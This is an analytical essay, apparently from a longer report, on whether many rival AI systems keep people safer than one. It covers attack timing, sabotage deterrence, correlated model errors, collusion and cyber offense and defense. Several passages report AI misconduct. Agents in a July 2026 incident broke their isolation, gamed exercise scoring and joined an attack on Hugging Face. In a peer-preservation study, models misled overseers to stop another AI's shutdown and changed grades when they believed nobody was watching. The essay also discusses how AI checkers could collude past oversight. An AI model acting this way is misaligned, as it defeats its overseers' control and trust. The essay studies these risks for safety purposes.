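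For example, with an average lag of 60 days, an attack that takes 6 days and a defense that takes 3, the leader is almost certain to win. With a lag of 15 days, an attack that takes 30 and the same defense time, the leader's chance of winning is about 0.3%, because the rival's defense is usually ready by day 18. The times vary a little around these averages, so the results are probabilities.

If both systems take the same time to go from first existing to being able to attack, that time cancels out of the calculation. Gradual progress therefore helps only if it shortens the lag between the systems or gives defenders more time relative to attackers. LeCun expects both slow progress and quick imitation, and in this model the protection comes from the quick imitation.

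Suppose a rival needs a week to defend itself. At today's lags, a leader seven weeks ahead wins in the model if its attack takes less than eight weeks, and a leader four months ahead has over four months to finish. Nobody knows how long an attack would take. Hacking a rival and corrupting its training might take days, whereas winning elections or buying up the world's chips would probably take years. The lags Epoch measures would protect followers against slow methods but not fast ones.

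A leader also has to want to attack. In a fuller version of the model, each AI weighs the value of winning against the harm of failing. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, leaving its rivals alone at 50 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 50%. If a failed attack is instead worth 45, a chance of about 9% is enough. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that leaders will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade.

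The same models give more encouraging results when there are more rivals. If the attempts are independent, an attacker with a 90% chance of defeating each rival has a 59% chance of defeating all five and a 12% chance of defeating all twenty. It also has to divide its resources among them. And an AI that doesn't know whether it is in the lead has a reason to defend itself first, because a hidden rival may be preparing to attack. This is probably the best argument for having many developers with similarly powerful systems, though it assumes that the leader cannot disable several of them through a weakness they share.

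Rivals can also combine. In strategy games with several human players, an early lead rarely lasts, because the others gang up on the leader. A leader twice as powerful as each of five rivals is weaker than the five together. But if a four-month lag came to mean a 16-fold difference in power, even fifteen followers together would be weaker than the leader. A coalition also needs time to form, and its members need to trust one another. The leader could offer some of them deals to stay out, though they couldn't be sure it would keep its promises once it no longer needed them.

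Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favor a world of many systems. They reason that if one in ten systems is aligned, a single dominant system has a 90% chance of being misaligned, but a large population would include some aligned systems that could bargain for humanity. They compare humanity's position to that of a small state in an alliance. Their view is more optimistic than the majority rule, under which a population with so few aligned systems would almost certainly end in catastrophe. They concede that long wars between the systems could kill human bystanders.

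Keeping rival systems comparable in power also has a drawback. Secure computers and well-defended laboratories stop a misaligned leading system from taking over, but also stop an aligned one from disabling a misaligned rival. Someone who fears a dominant system more than a mix of aligned and misaligned ones should accept that drawback.

### Keeping rivals level by threat

States could restrain a leader in AI by threatening to sabotage its projects. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Nuclear deterrence threatens a devastating reply to a first strike, while under MAIM rivals act before any attack, disabling a project that looks likely to give one state control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and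 go as far as missile strikes on data centers. The expectation of sabotage should deter each state from openly bidding for dominance.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are describing a situation that may soon exist between the major powers, not recommending attacks. To make it more stable, they propose steps such as building data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and improving communication, so that nobody mistakes an ordinary project for a threatening one. The purpose is not to keep every country equally strong, and a state could stay behind for years under MAIM as long as it could still wreck the leader's attempt to dominate it.

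The main objection is that states cannot see one another's progress well enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that spies will count chips and data centers, but a breakthrough may come from a better algorithm. DeepSeek spent much less than American companies, and its R1 model surprised senior officials in Washington when it was released in January 2025. A state may lose everything if it misses such an advance, or it may mistake a large purchase of chips for a race to superintelligence and attack a project that was only meant to provide cloud computing.

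Rapid AI progress makes both mistakes more likely. If capability doubles every month and intelligence officers need two months to confirm a report, the project is four times as capable by the time they are sure. Leaders who know this may strike on weak evidence, and rivals who expect them to may strike first. Development spread over many laboratories would be harder to monitor, and the spying that deterrence requires would also let states steal the technology.

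*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds a condition for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) that is hard to meet. Security at the leading projects would have to be strong enough to keep models from criminals and terrorists, but weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the work. The states would also need clear limits that they could monitor, such as a ban on training a model above some level of cyber ability. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that MAIM can deter states only if they already believe in it, and that better chips and algorithms will probably make it temporary. It notes that an unrestrained race also carries a risk of escalation.

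AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, argues that states will have strong reasons to threaten sabotage whatever anyone proposes, because a state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to neutralize its rivals' nuclear weapons. That is a good answer to people who think the proposal itself creates the danger. It does not answer Arnold, because a state with a strong reason to strike still has to notice what its rival is doing and know when to act.

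## Check whether the systems would fail together or join forces

Having several equally capable AI systems protects people only if the systems remain rivals. Five companies might each own one, and the public could still in effect face a single opponent if the systems share a flaw or cooperate. Systems can fail together without any contact, just as three smoke detectors from the same faulty batch will all stay silent in the same fire. Collusion means that systems meant to check each other cooperate against the people they serve.

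### Why separately built systems can go wrong together

A correlated failure happens when several systems go wrong together because they share a cause. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines, banks and hospitals that had little to do with one another had to stop work on the same day because they relied on the same supplier.

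AI developers train their models on much the same public web pages, books and code, so a common mistake in that text can end up in every model. If most online descriptions of a chemical leave out one of its dangers, models from five companies may all advise a factory that the chemical is safe to store indoors.

Developers also use similar training methods. After a model has learned to predict text, they adjust it using ratings of its answers from people or other models. If raters prefer confident answers to honest doubt, every company that trains this way will get a model that tends to bluff, even if the companies share no data. This is probably more worrying than a shared gap in knowledge, because it affects how the systems behave and not only what they know.

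Models also learn from one another. A developer who distills a better model copies some of its flaws along with its abilities. If Moonshot AI distilled an American model to make Kimi K3, as it has been accused of doing, a customer who bought both would get less variety than their different nationalities suggest. The same thing can happen by accident, since chatbots' answers are now common on the web and later models train on them. And many small developers start from the same few open-weight models.

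### How alike the mistakes are

Researchers can partly measure whether systems would fail together by comparing the wrong answers that models give. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another leaderboard. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first set and 60% on the second. Picking wrong answers at random would give about 13% and 33%.

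Suppose three models vote on an answer and two of them are wrong. If those two pick different wrong answers, the vote is split and somebody may look into it. If they pick the same one, they outvote the model that was right. At the rates in the second set, the wrong answer would win in 60% of such cases rather than 33%.

However, students would also agree on wrong answers more often than chance, because people who write multiple-choice questions try to make some of the wrong answers tempting. Some of the 60% may therefore come from the questions and not from anything the models share. But Kim and colleagues also cite work by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' responses on creative tasks resemble one another much more than people's do, which tempting wrong answers can't explain.

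Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, were more likely to give the same answer when both were wrong. So were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public statement that the two were related. On this test, using both models for safety would have been little different from using one.

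The same team had 20 models rate résumés for 30 jobs and then simulated a labor market in which each employer interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% got none. Employers should agree to some extent, because some applicants really are better for the job, but 20% is roughly the share that would get no interview if only five or six employers chose at random.

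Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a stricter measure, because two very accurate models agree most of the time just by being right. Their score is

(observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

If two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of questions and will pick the same wrong answer on about 0.3%, so they will agree on 81.3%. If they actually agree on 90.7%, the score is about 0.5, halfway between unrelated mistakes and complete agreement. The full version of the score also accounts for how confident each model is in each option.

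One study sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. The trend was stronger among models that developers had trained further to follow instructions, which suggests that training methods matter as well as data. Including a few models with an unusual internal design did not seem to make the mistakes much more varied.

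Shared mistakes also cause problems when one model checks another. In a separate experiment, nine models judged the answers of 39 others to 8,707 hard questions without seeing the correct answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller Qwen model had been right only 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

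A less capable checker can catch more mistakes than a more capable one if it is less similar to the system it checks. Suppose a system makes ten dangerous mistakes. A checker that normally catches 90% of mistakes, but only 50% of those made by systems similar to it, would miss five. A less capable checker that catches 70% of mistakes from any system would miss three. Such a checker is hard to find when less capable systems can't detect the mistakes, because the most capable models are also the most similar to each other.

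Both studies used questions with fixed answers to test models that developers have since replaced. They are good evidence that models from different companies can make the same mistakes, but much weaker evidence about whether models share goals. Two models may give the same wrong answer about a battle in 1415 without any tendency to seize power. The danger for alignment is that two models may both have learned to hide failures from their users, even if their knowledge is quite different.

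### What shared failures do to the odds

The earlier calculation with five systems assumed that each had a 20% chance of being dangerous regardless of the others. Suppose instead that half the time a shared cause makes all five safe or all five dangerous, with a 20% chance that they are dangerous, and that the other half of the time they are independent. When they share a cause, the risk is 20% however many dangerous systems it takes to cause a catastrophe, just as with one dominant system. The overall risk is the average of that 20% and the risk when the systems are independent.

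| What it takes to cause a catastrophe | Always independent | Shared draw half the time | Always a shared draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of five is dangerous | 67% | 44% | 20% |
| At least three of five | 5.8% | 12.9% | 20% |
| All five | 0.03% | 10% | 20% |

Under the majority rule, for example, the risk is half of 5.8% plus half of 20%, or 12.9%. Correlation makes the five systems behave more like one. This removes much of the protection of having several systems when good ones can outvote bad ones, but it also removes some of the danger when a single bad system is enough to cause harm, because there are fewer separate chances for something to go wrong.

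Adding systems cannot make up for this. With 101 systems and the majority rule, the risk is almost zero when the systems are independent but still 20% when they share a draw. If they share a draw half the time, the total risk cannot fall below 10%.

Shared draws also mean a smaller increase in risk from racing cancels the benefit of having several projects. If the five share a draw half the time, this happens under the majority rule once each project's chance of being dangerous passes about 0.27, instead of 0.33 when all draws are independent.

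"Half the time" is an illustration, not an estimate. Nobody knows how often advanced systems would share a dangerous goal, and we can't infer it from the 60% agreement on exam questions. But the risk depends heavily on it. The 0.03% risk that all five systems are dangerous assumes they are independent. The risk is about 300 times as high if they share a draw half the time, and more than 30 times as high if they do so only one time in twenty.

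Shared blind spots can also weaken the systems that are aligned. If four of five systems are aligned but all four overlook the same kind of attack, the fifth may need to find only one weakness to get past them all, and their majority would offer little protection.

### Whether advanced systems would make a deal

Systems with separate flaws and separate goals could still cooperate. Yudkowsky (2022) argues in *AGI Ruin* that if twenty superintelligences with different goals existed alongside humanity, the natural outcome would be that "the 20 superintelligences cooperate with each other but not with humanity".

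AI systems with different goals could still make a deal. Suppose two systems want to use the world's resources for different purposes, each has an even chance of winning a fight, and a fight would destroy a fifth of the resources. Each can expect 40% of the original resources from fighting and 50% from splitting them evenly without a fight. They would have nothing to bargain about only if one side's gain were always exactly the other's loss.

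People who make such bargains worry about cheating. Yudkowsky thinks sufficiently advanced systems could avoid this problem by examining one another's code, or by reasoning about what it probably contains. In his example, one system designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, while another checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could offer the checker half the universe for approving a dangerous design. If the checker could verify that the designer would keep its promise, both would do better by cooperating than by exposing each other. Humans could not join the bargain, because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code and so could not tell whether it would keep its word.

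He also describes a deal that does not depend on trusting the other party's mind. The designer could include in its plans a new AI that the checker could see would divide the universe fairly. The checker would then have to understand only the new AI, which the designer could make as easy to understand as it likes.

It is unclear how soon systems could do any of this. Yudkowsky says human-level intelligences couldn't make the binding promises. He calls today's neural networks "giant inscrutable matrices", and a system would have to understand its rival's matrices far better than their makers do. It would also need to know that its rival was actually running the code it had examined, a practical problem that greater intelligence might not solve. So by his own account, playing AI systems off against one another might work for a while. He doesn't find that comforting, because he expects somebody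 to build a stronger system soon after the weaker ones and doubts that they could prevent it.

The argument also assumes that none of the twenty systems would represent human interests. If they were equally strong, two of them were aligned, and all twenty divided the world according to strength, the aligned pair would get a tenth, which might be plenty to keep everyone fed and safe. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein similarly hope that some aligned systems could bargain on humanity's behalf. Yudkowsky would answer that with current methods we should not expect even two aligned systems. Much of the disagreement about collusion is therefore about how hard alignment is.

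### Drexler's bounded services

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his books on nanotechnology, thinks collusion is avoidable even among systems that nobody trusts. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expects advanced AI to look more like a collection of services, each doing a limited job, than a collection of minds with their own plans.

In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler describes how such services could handle a large project, such as protecting a city from floods. Several models would compete to propose plans, and others would compete to find faults in them. People would use the criticism to choose a plan. Specialized systems would then carry out small parts of it within a budget and a schedule, while different systems monitored the work and reported to people. The arrangement might be much more capable than any engineering firm, but no single machine would be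 in charge of it.

Drexler sets out the conditions that help systems collude and the opposite ones that disrupt it:

| | Collusion is easier | Collusion is harder |
|---|---|---|
| Number of systems | Few | Many |
| Effect of one system refusing | The others can go ahead | The scheme fails |
| Similarity | Shared histories and goals | Different histories, opposed goals |
| Communication | Any system can reach any other | Only a few limited channels |
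| Decisions | Repeated, and visible to the others | Made once, with little visible |
| Knowledge of the situation | Every system knows it, and knows the others do | Each knows only what its job requires |

Drexler argues that good engineering already favors conditions that make it harder for AI systems to collude. Varied proposals and varied critics give better answers, and systems with few connections are easier to maintain. A model that treats each problem separately, with no memory of the last one, gives more consistent results and also cannot reward another system for earlier help. In *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, he adds that large conspiracies are hard even for people, because somebody defects, and that deliberate variety could make collusion between AI systems almost certain to fail.

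The second row of the table matters most. If one report is enough to stop a dangerous plan, the plan succeeds only if every critic stays silent. Suppose ten critics each have a 30% chance of reporting it. If they are independent, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If their shared training makes them all behave alike half the time, that chance rises to about 36%. Drexler's design aims for a world in which a catastrophe can happen only if every system is dangerous, and shared failures do the most damage in that case.

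If one critic can stop a plan, a misaligned or mistaken critic could block good plans. When a critic objected, people would have to decide whether it was right, perhaps without fully understanding the design themselves. If most alarms turned out to be false, they would be tempted to overrule the critics.

Drexler and Yudkowsky are partly answering different questions. Drexler argues that people can prevent collusion if they set out to, at least among systems that answer questions. Yudkowsky describes what he expects sufficiently intelligent agents to do if nothing stops them, and he doubts that a human arrangement could stop them for long. Drexler's case is stronger for a single laboratory or ministry, which can decide what each system knows and whom it can contact. In a world of many owners, nobody makes those decisions for all the systems. Customers also like agents that remember past work,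 use the internet and negotiate with other agents, and each of those features makes collusion easier.

### What happened when copies could talk

An incident in July 2026 accidentally tested some of these conditions. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents through hacking exercises and intended each to work alone. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a few days. Around 700 of them later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

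Most of the agents' joint effort went into getting credit for exercises they had not properly solved. Many had unsolvable exercises because of mistakes in the test. They divided the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. They also developed rules for sharing equipment, although these sometimes broke down and led to conflict. METR found that together they reached goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. In the period METR studied, they did not find a general way to fool the automatic scoring.

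Some agents also ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on their exercise but would give the others useful information, which is surprising if you expect each copy to pursue only its own score. When the attack began, over 90% of the agents that had been in the group for at least four hours quickly joined in. They recognized that the attack was outside their task. According to METR, they joined because they believed it would help the group's project and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers".

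The number of agents did little to prevent cooperation, and Drexler's table suggests why. The group could carry on without the agents that refused to join. The agents were similar, they could all reach one another, and they had days to see who was being helpful. If OpenAI's isolation had worked, there would have been no group to join, which supports Drexler's emphasis on limiting communication. The case also shows that these limits can fail at one of the world's leading AI companies.

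It is weak evidence about whether rival models would cooperate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a summary by one of the investigators, reports that the main participant was a single unreleased OpenAI model and that another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5% of the activity. The agents were therefore mostly copies of one model, with the same training and nearly the same aim, and nothing put them in conflict. A Google model and an OpenAI model working for competing firms would have had less in common and more to lose by helping each other.

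The agents were also cooperating to pass a test, not to take power. Greenblatt says they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans rather than the scoring program. The investigators could also learn only so much in six days at OpenAI, and they relied heavily on AI to read a huge volume of records, a method METR admits was often unreliable.

### Models that protect other models

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) comes closer to the question of rival developers. Its experiments cover eight models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The researchers gave each model a task that could lead to another AI being shut down. They didn't ask the model to protect the other AI. It learned only that the other AI existed and how the two had interacted before.

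All eight models sometimes tried to protect the other AI against their instructions, by giving misleading information or interfering with the shutdown. They did this more often for AIs that had been cooperative, but they also did it for ones they recognized as uncooperative. The highest rate, for a cooperative AI, was 99% of trials, which wasn't typical. Dawn Song, the Berkeley computer scientist who led the research, told Fortune (2026) that the models worked out the relationship from documents they found during the task. In some cases, a model assigned to grade another did so honestly when it believed people were watching and changed the grades when it believed they weren't.

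These models had not bargained with anyone. Fortune (2026) later reported that the researchers suggested the models were copying the way people protect one another, which appears throughout their training text, or were generally averse to harming other agents. If either explanation is right, this is a correlated failure that looks like collusion. Six companies trained their models separately, and all the models ended up with the same tendency to shield an AI from its overseers. Systems with this tendency could protect one another without reading one another's code or agreeing on how to divide anything.

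It is less clear whether the tendency would persist in ordinary use. The models had little to gain by letting the other AI be shut down, and experimenters can create situations that rarely occur elsewhere. A more demanding test would clearly reward a model for exposing a rival company's system, as commercial competition would. Developers might also be able to train the tendency away. But anyone who plans to use a trustworthy AI to stop a dangerous one should first find out whether it will shut the other one down.

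## Check who gains when attackers and defenders have the same AI

Even if aligned systems reliably opposed misaligned ones of equal strength, one side could still have an advantage, because attackers and defenders do different jobs and the same AI may help more with one than the other. For example, if a burglar's robot can open any lock in a minute and the homeowner's identical robot needs an hour to fit a better lock, the burglar gains. But if the AI is good at watching camera footage, the homeowner gains, because the burglar has no footage to watch.

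In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, Glaser and Kaufmann measure the balance between attack and defense by dividing the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. Suppose a country has spent $100 million on its defenses and an invader would need $300 million to beat them. The ratio is 3. If AI halves both costs, the ratio is still 3. But if AI makes attacking ten times cheaper and defending only twice as cheap, the invader needs $30 million to beat defenses that cost $50 million. The ratio falls to 0.6, so attacking is now cheaper than defending even though both sides have the same AI.

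Timing matters too. An attacker can choose when to strike, while a defense has to be ready beforehand.

### Why more effort can favor attack first and defense later

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) ask what happens when both sides invest more. They use simple models of a ground invasion and of cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both models, extra investment favors attack when investment is low and defense when it is high.

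If invaders and defenders each have ten soldiers on a border 100 kilometers long, the invaders can walk through a gap. If each side has 100,000, the defenders can put a thousand soldiers on every kilometer, and the invaders have to fight their way through.

Something similar can happen with software. Suppose attackers and defenders use the same AI to search a program with 20 flaws, and each side has the same independent chance, p, of finding any given flaw. The attackers get in if they find a flaw that the defenders have not repaired. If the defenders repair everything they find, the attackers' chance of getting in is p(1 − p) for each flaw and 1 − (1 − p(1 − p))²⁰ for the whole program.

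| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Attackers get in if defenders repair all they find | Attackers get in if defenders repair nine in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 18% |
| 10% | 85% | 85% |
| 50% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 90% | 85% | 98% |
| 99% | 18% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 2% | 88% |

If defenders repair every flaw they find, better AI on both sides makes the program less safe until each side finds half the flaws, and safer after that. If defenders leave a tenth of the flaws they find unrepaired, the program never becomes safe, because the attackers find those too. So an AI that is excellent at finding flaws is not enough for the defenders.

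Real software is more complicated than this. Programmers keep adding flaws, and attackers often need several flaws to do much damage. The two sides' searches may not be independent either. If both use the same model, they will tend to find the same flaws, which helps the defenders as long as they fix those flaws before attackers use them.

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* connects this result to AI that mainly scales up what people can already do. The result is less useful for AI that makes a new kind of attack possible. It also doesn't show whether a government has passed the point at which more effort favors defense.

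### How much harm one breach does

Suppose attackers try once against each of 1,000 targets, and each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success. The chance that they all fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so there is a 63% chance of at least one breach. If better defenses halve the chance of success to 0.05%, the risk falls to 39%. But if AI also lets the attackers make twice as many attempts, the risk goes back up to 63%, even though each attempt is half as likely to succeed.

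If the targets are online shops, this hardly matters. There is one breach on average, and if it costs $1 million to fix, that comes to $1,000 per shop, which they can insure against. If the targets are laboratories that each store a virus able to kill millions, the chance of a disaster is 63%. To reduce it to about 1%, the defenders would have to make each attempt a hundred times less likely to succeed, and they would have to improve again whenever the attackers found a way to try more often.

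Nuisances can also add up to a catastrophe if they happen at once. A hospital that loses its computers can send patients to the hospital down the road, unless the same flaw has shut that one down too.

### Buterin's program for speeding up defense

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, wants people to deliberately shift these odds toward defenders. In 2023 he published "My techno-optimism", which Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Buterin agrees that technology has mostly been good for people, but he thinks it matters which technologies arrive first. He would speed up the ones that protect people without giving anyone power over them, such as vaccines, clean indoor air, secure software and tools for checking claims. He calls this d/acc, for defensive or decentralized acceleration.

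In the example with 1,000 targets, d/acc means lowering each attempt's chance of success faster than attackers can multiply their attempts. It also has a political purpose. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Buterin said that island powers protected by the sea had tended to value freedom and trade, whereas people on the Mongolian steppe had to conquer or be conquered. The history is more mixed, since military rulers governed Japan, also an island country, for centuries. Still, his argument is a reason to want defenses that ordinary people can own, because a population that depends on a protector has to hope the protector keeps treating it well.

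Buterin accepts that attack may stay easier than defense in some fields, and he doesn't think this alone dooms the program. That seems right for most kinds of crime, but it is less convincing in fields where a single successful attack could kill most people.

Defensive work can be hard to fund. For example, a company that cleans the air in a railway station can't easily charge each passenger who doesn't catch a disease. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, noted that Buterin's essay leaves open how people would fund such work. Buterin discussed how to fund these public goods in a follow-up essay in January 2025. According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025), he also proposed legal liability for those who use, deploy or develop AI, and a worldwide "soft pause" that could cut available computing power by 90 to 99%. The pause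 fits awkwardly with the rest of his proposals, since somebody would need the power to impose it on every large owner of chips.

In July 2025, Buterin applied these ideas to *AI 2027*, a forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the blogger Scott Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027. Kokotajlo (2025) reposted Buterin's reply with his own comments in *Vitalik’s Response to AI 2027*. In Buterin's summary, the scenario ends by 2030 with either a utopia, at least from an American perspective, or everyone's death.

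His main objection is that the leading AI in the scenario becomes far more capable while everyone else's defenses barely improve. He argues that a world whose AI can cure most diseases should also have much better ways to detect and block engineered ones. It should have more secure computers and AI assistants that protect people from manipulation. He concludes that spreading capability widely may be safer than helping one "good" project stay ahead.

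Buterin's reply is a fair criticism of any story in which only the attacker improves. But by the end of the scenario, governments rely on the AI systems that later turn on them, so those systems would design and run many of the defenses. His reply works best if people build the defenses early and can check them without trusting the most capable AI.

### Software: finding flaws and repairing them

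Software offers the best evidence, because both sides have been using AI on it. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a company network, Anthropic's Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10, according to IDM's *OpenAI Daybreak Joins AI Cybersecurity Arms Race*. OpenAI later reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had finished it in 7 of 10. Ten attempts is a small sample, but a rise from two to seven is probably not just luck. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so these results don't show what happens when somebody fights back, as Hugging Face's staff had to in July 2026.

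Defenders can use the same skill to find flaws in their own programs. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations access to Mythos Preview for this purpose. After the first month, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

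Mozilla has paid staff who know the code, but much of the world's software depends on open-source projects that a few volunteers maintain. Research by the Linux Foundation and Harvard, cited in OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), found that in 94% of the widely used projects studied, fewer than ten developers wrote over 90% of the code added in a year. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to such projects. The May figures come from Coopersmith (2026), *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and the November figures from Anthropic (2026).

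| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be repaired | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be repaired | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog tripled even though the share of repaired flaws doubled. The maintainers repaired about three flaws a day between the two dates. At that rate they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent them no more flaws. Anthropic also had about 38,000 candidate flaws, most of which no outside firm had reviewed.

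The backlog is probably less dangerous than it looks. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. It may also miss repairs that nobody announces. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company removed many duplicates before the November count, so the two columns are not perfectly comparable.

Outsiders have had trouble checking the numbers. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Anthropic's September summary gave 421 repaired flaws while its detailed ledger listed 202. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The security expert Bruce Schneier had already complained about the first report in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security), saying that Anthropic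 was asking people to trust it without releasing details. If Claude exaggerates how serious flaws are, maintainers have fewer urgent repairs to make than its ratings suggest, but they waste time finding out which ones are urgent.

OpenAI's figures look much better. By June 2026, the tool in its Daybreak program had scanned more than 30,000 collections of code. People had marked over 70,000 flaws as fixed, and OpenAI's software had judged about 500,000 more to be fixed. OpenAI gives no total for the flaws it found, so we can't work out what share remains open. The difference may be largely due to who fixes the flaws. Anthropic also reported that its business customers had repaired over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, which it attributed to companies fixing their own code rather than waiting for volunteers.

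AI can find security flaws and write repairs faster than people can put those repairs into use. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI's agents searched Linux, the open-source system that runs most servers and all Android phones. They found 948 separate flaws that would let an ordinary user take full control of a machine, at a cost of about $1,279 each, and wrote a repair for every one. When the scan and the analysis ended after ten days, the maintainers had adopted repairs for 61, and another 43 were awaiting release. People still have to check that each repair works and doesn't break something else, and then every user has to install it.

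There are also signs that defenders may catch up. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, writing in November that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true". The article also cites Google figures showing that the number of flaws disclosed each month has more than doubled since the start of 2026. The number that attackers exploit has risen similarly, so attackers are benefiting too.

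Garfinkel and Dafoe's idea works in defenders' favor only if different searchers keep finding the same flaws, so that few remain that only attackers know about. This does happen. Garrity counted 18 flaws that maintainers had repaired before Anthropic told them. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes critical flaws in PHP, a language behind many websites, that the security firms Calif and Wiz found independently. But organizing the repair took about two months, and an attacker with similar AI could have found the same flaws in that time.

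Other evidence suggests that many flaws remain to be found. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) reports that the model found 81 more high-severity flaws in Firefox after rounds of repairs with several generations of models. A stronger model apparently finds flaws that weaker ones missed. Defenders who have finished with one generation of AI therefore have to start again with the next, and they are safe only if they get it early enough.

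### Giving defenders a head start

AI companies are trying to give defenders a head start with their best cyber models. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two levels of access for people and organizations whose identity and purpose OpenAI has checked. Daybreak Blue removes some of the safeguards on general models, and Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security work. In OpenAI's test of sensitive requests, such as proving that a flaw is exploitable, GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95%, while the ordinary GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5%, or 2% with Blue access.

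Defenders' head start lasts only until attackers have similar AI, which may be roughly four to seven months, AISI's estimate of the lag for open-weight models. Anthropic says that maintainers take two weeks on average to repair a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, and companies usually wait another 45 days or so before publishing the details, so that users can update. The total of about two months fits within the head start. But defenders can't clear a backlog of several years in that time, so they have to identify the most dangerous flaws and fix those first.

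The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report in which security researchers said the restrictions on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against criminals, who can strip the safeguards from open-weight models. The restrictions also create a political problem, because a private company decides who counts as a defender. And defenders have a head start only if they get the AI before everyone else, which is a problem for anyone who wants AI systems to be as evenly matched as possible.

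### Biology: years of work against a fast-spreading disease

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that attack has a structural advantage in biology because diseases spread by themselves and the deaths they cause can't be reversed. By contrast, a company can restore its computers after most cyberattacks. Defenders against a disease have to detect the outbreak, then develop, test and manufacture a vaccine or treatment and deliver it to huge numbers of people, which can take years. COVID-19 vaccines were developed unusually fast, but this still took most of 2020, and about 1.5 million people had died by the time the first countries approved one.

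Having the same AI as attackers may not help defenders much here. Suppose a response takes 300 days: 10 to design a vaccine and 290 to test, manufacture and deliver it. AI that designs vaccines ten times faster would save nine days. If a would-be attacker mainly lacks knowledge, the same AI might provide most of it. Amodei's argument is about attacks that succeed, though, and doesn't establish how many people could carry one out.

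A randomized trial published in February 2026 gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of biology tasks. Some could use AI models from mid-2025, and the others could use only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2% (about four of 77) completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% (about five of 76) of those without, so the models gave no visible advantage. But with so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect, even a doubling of the success rate.

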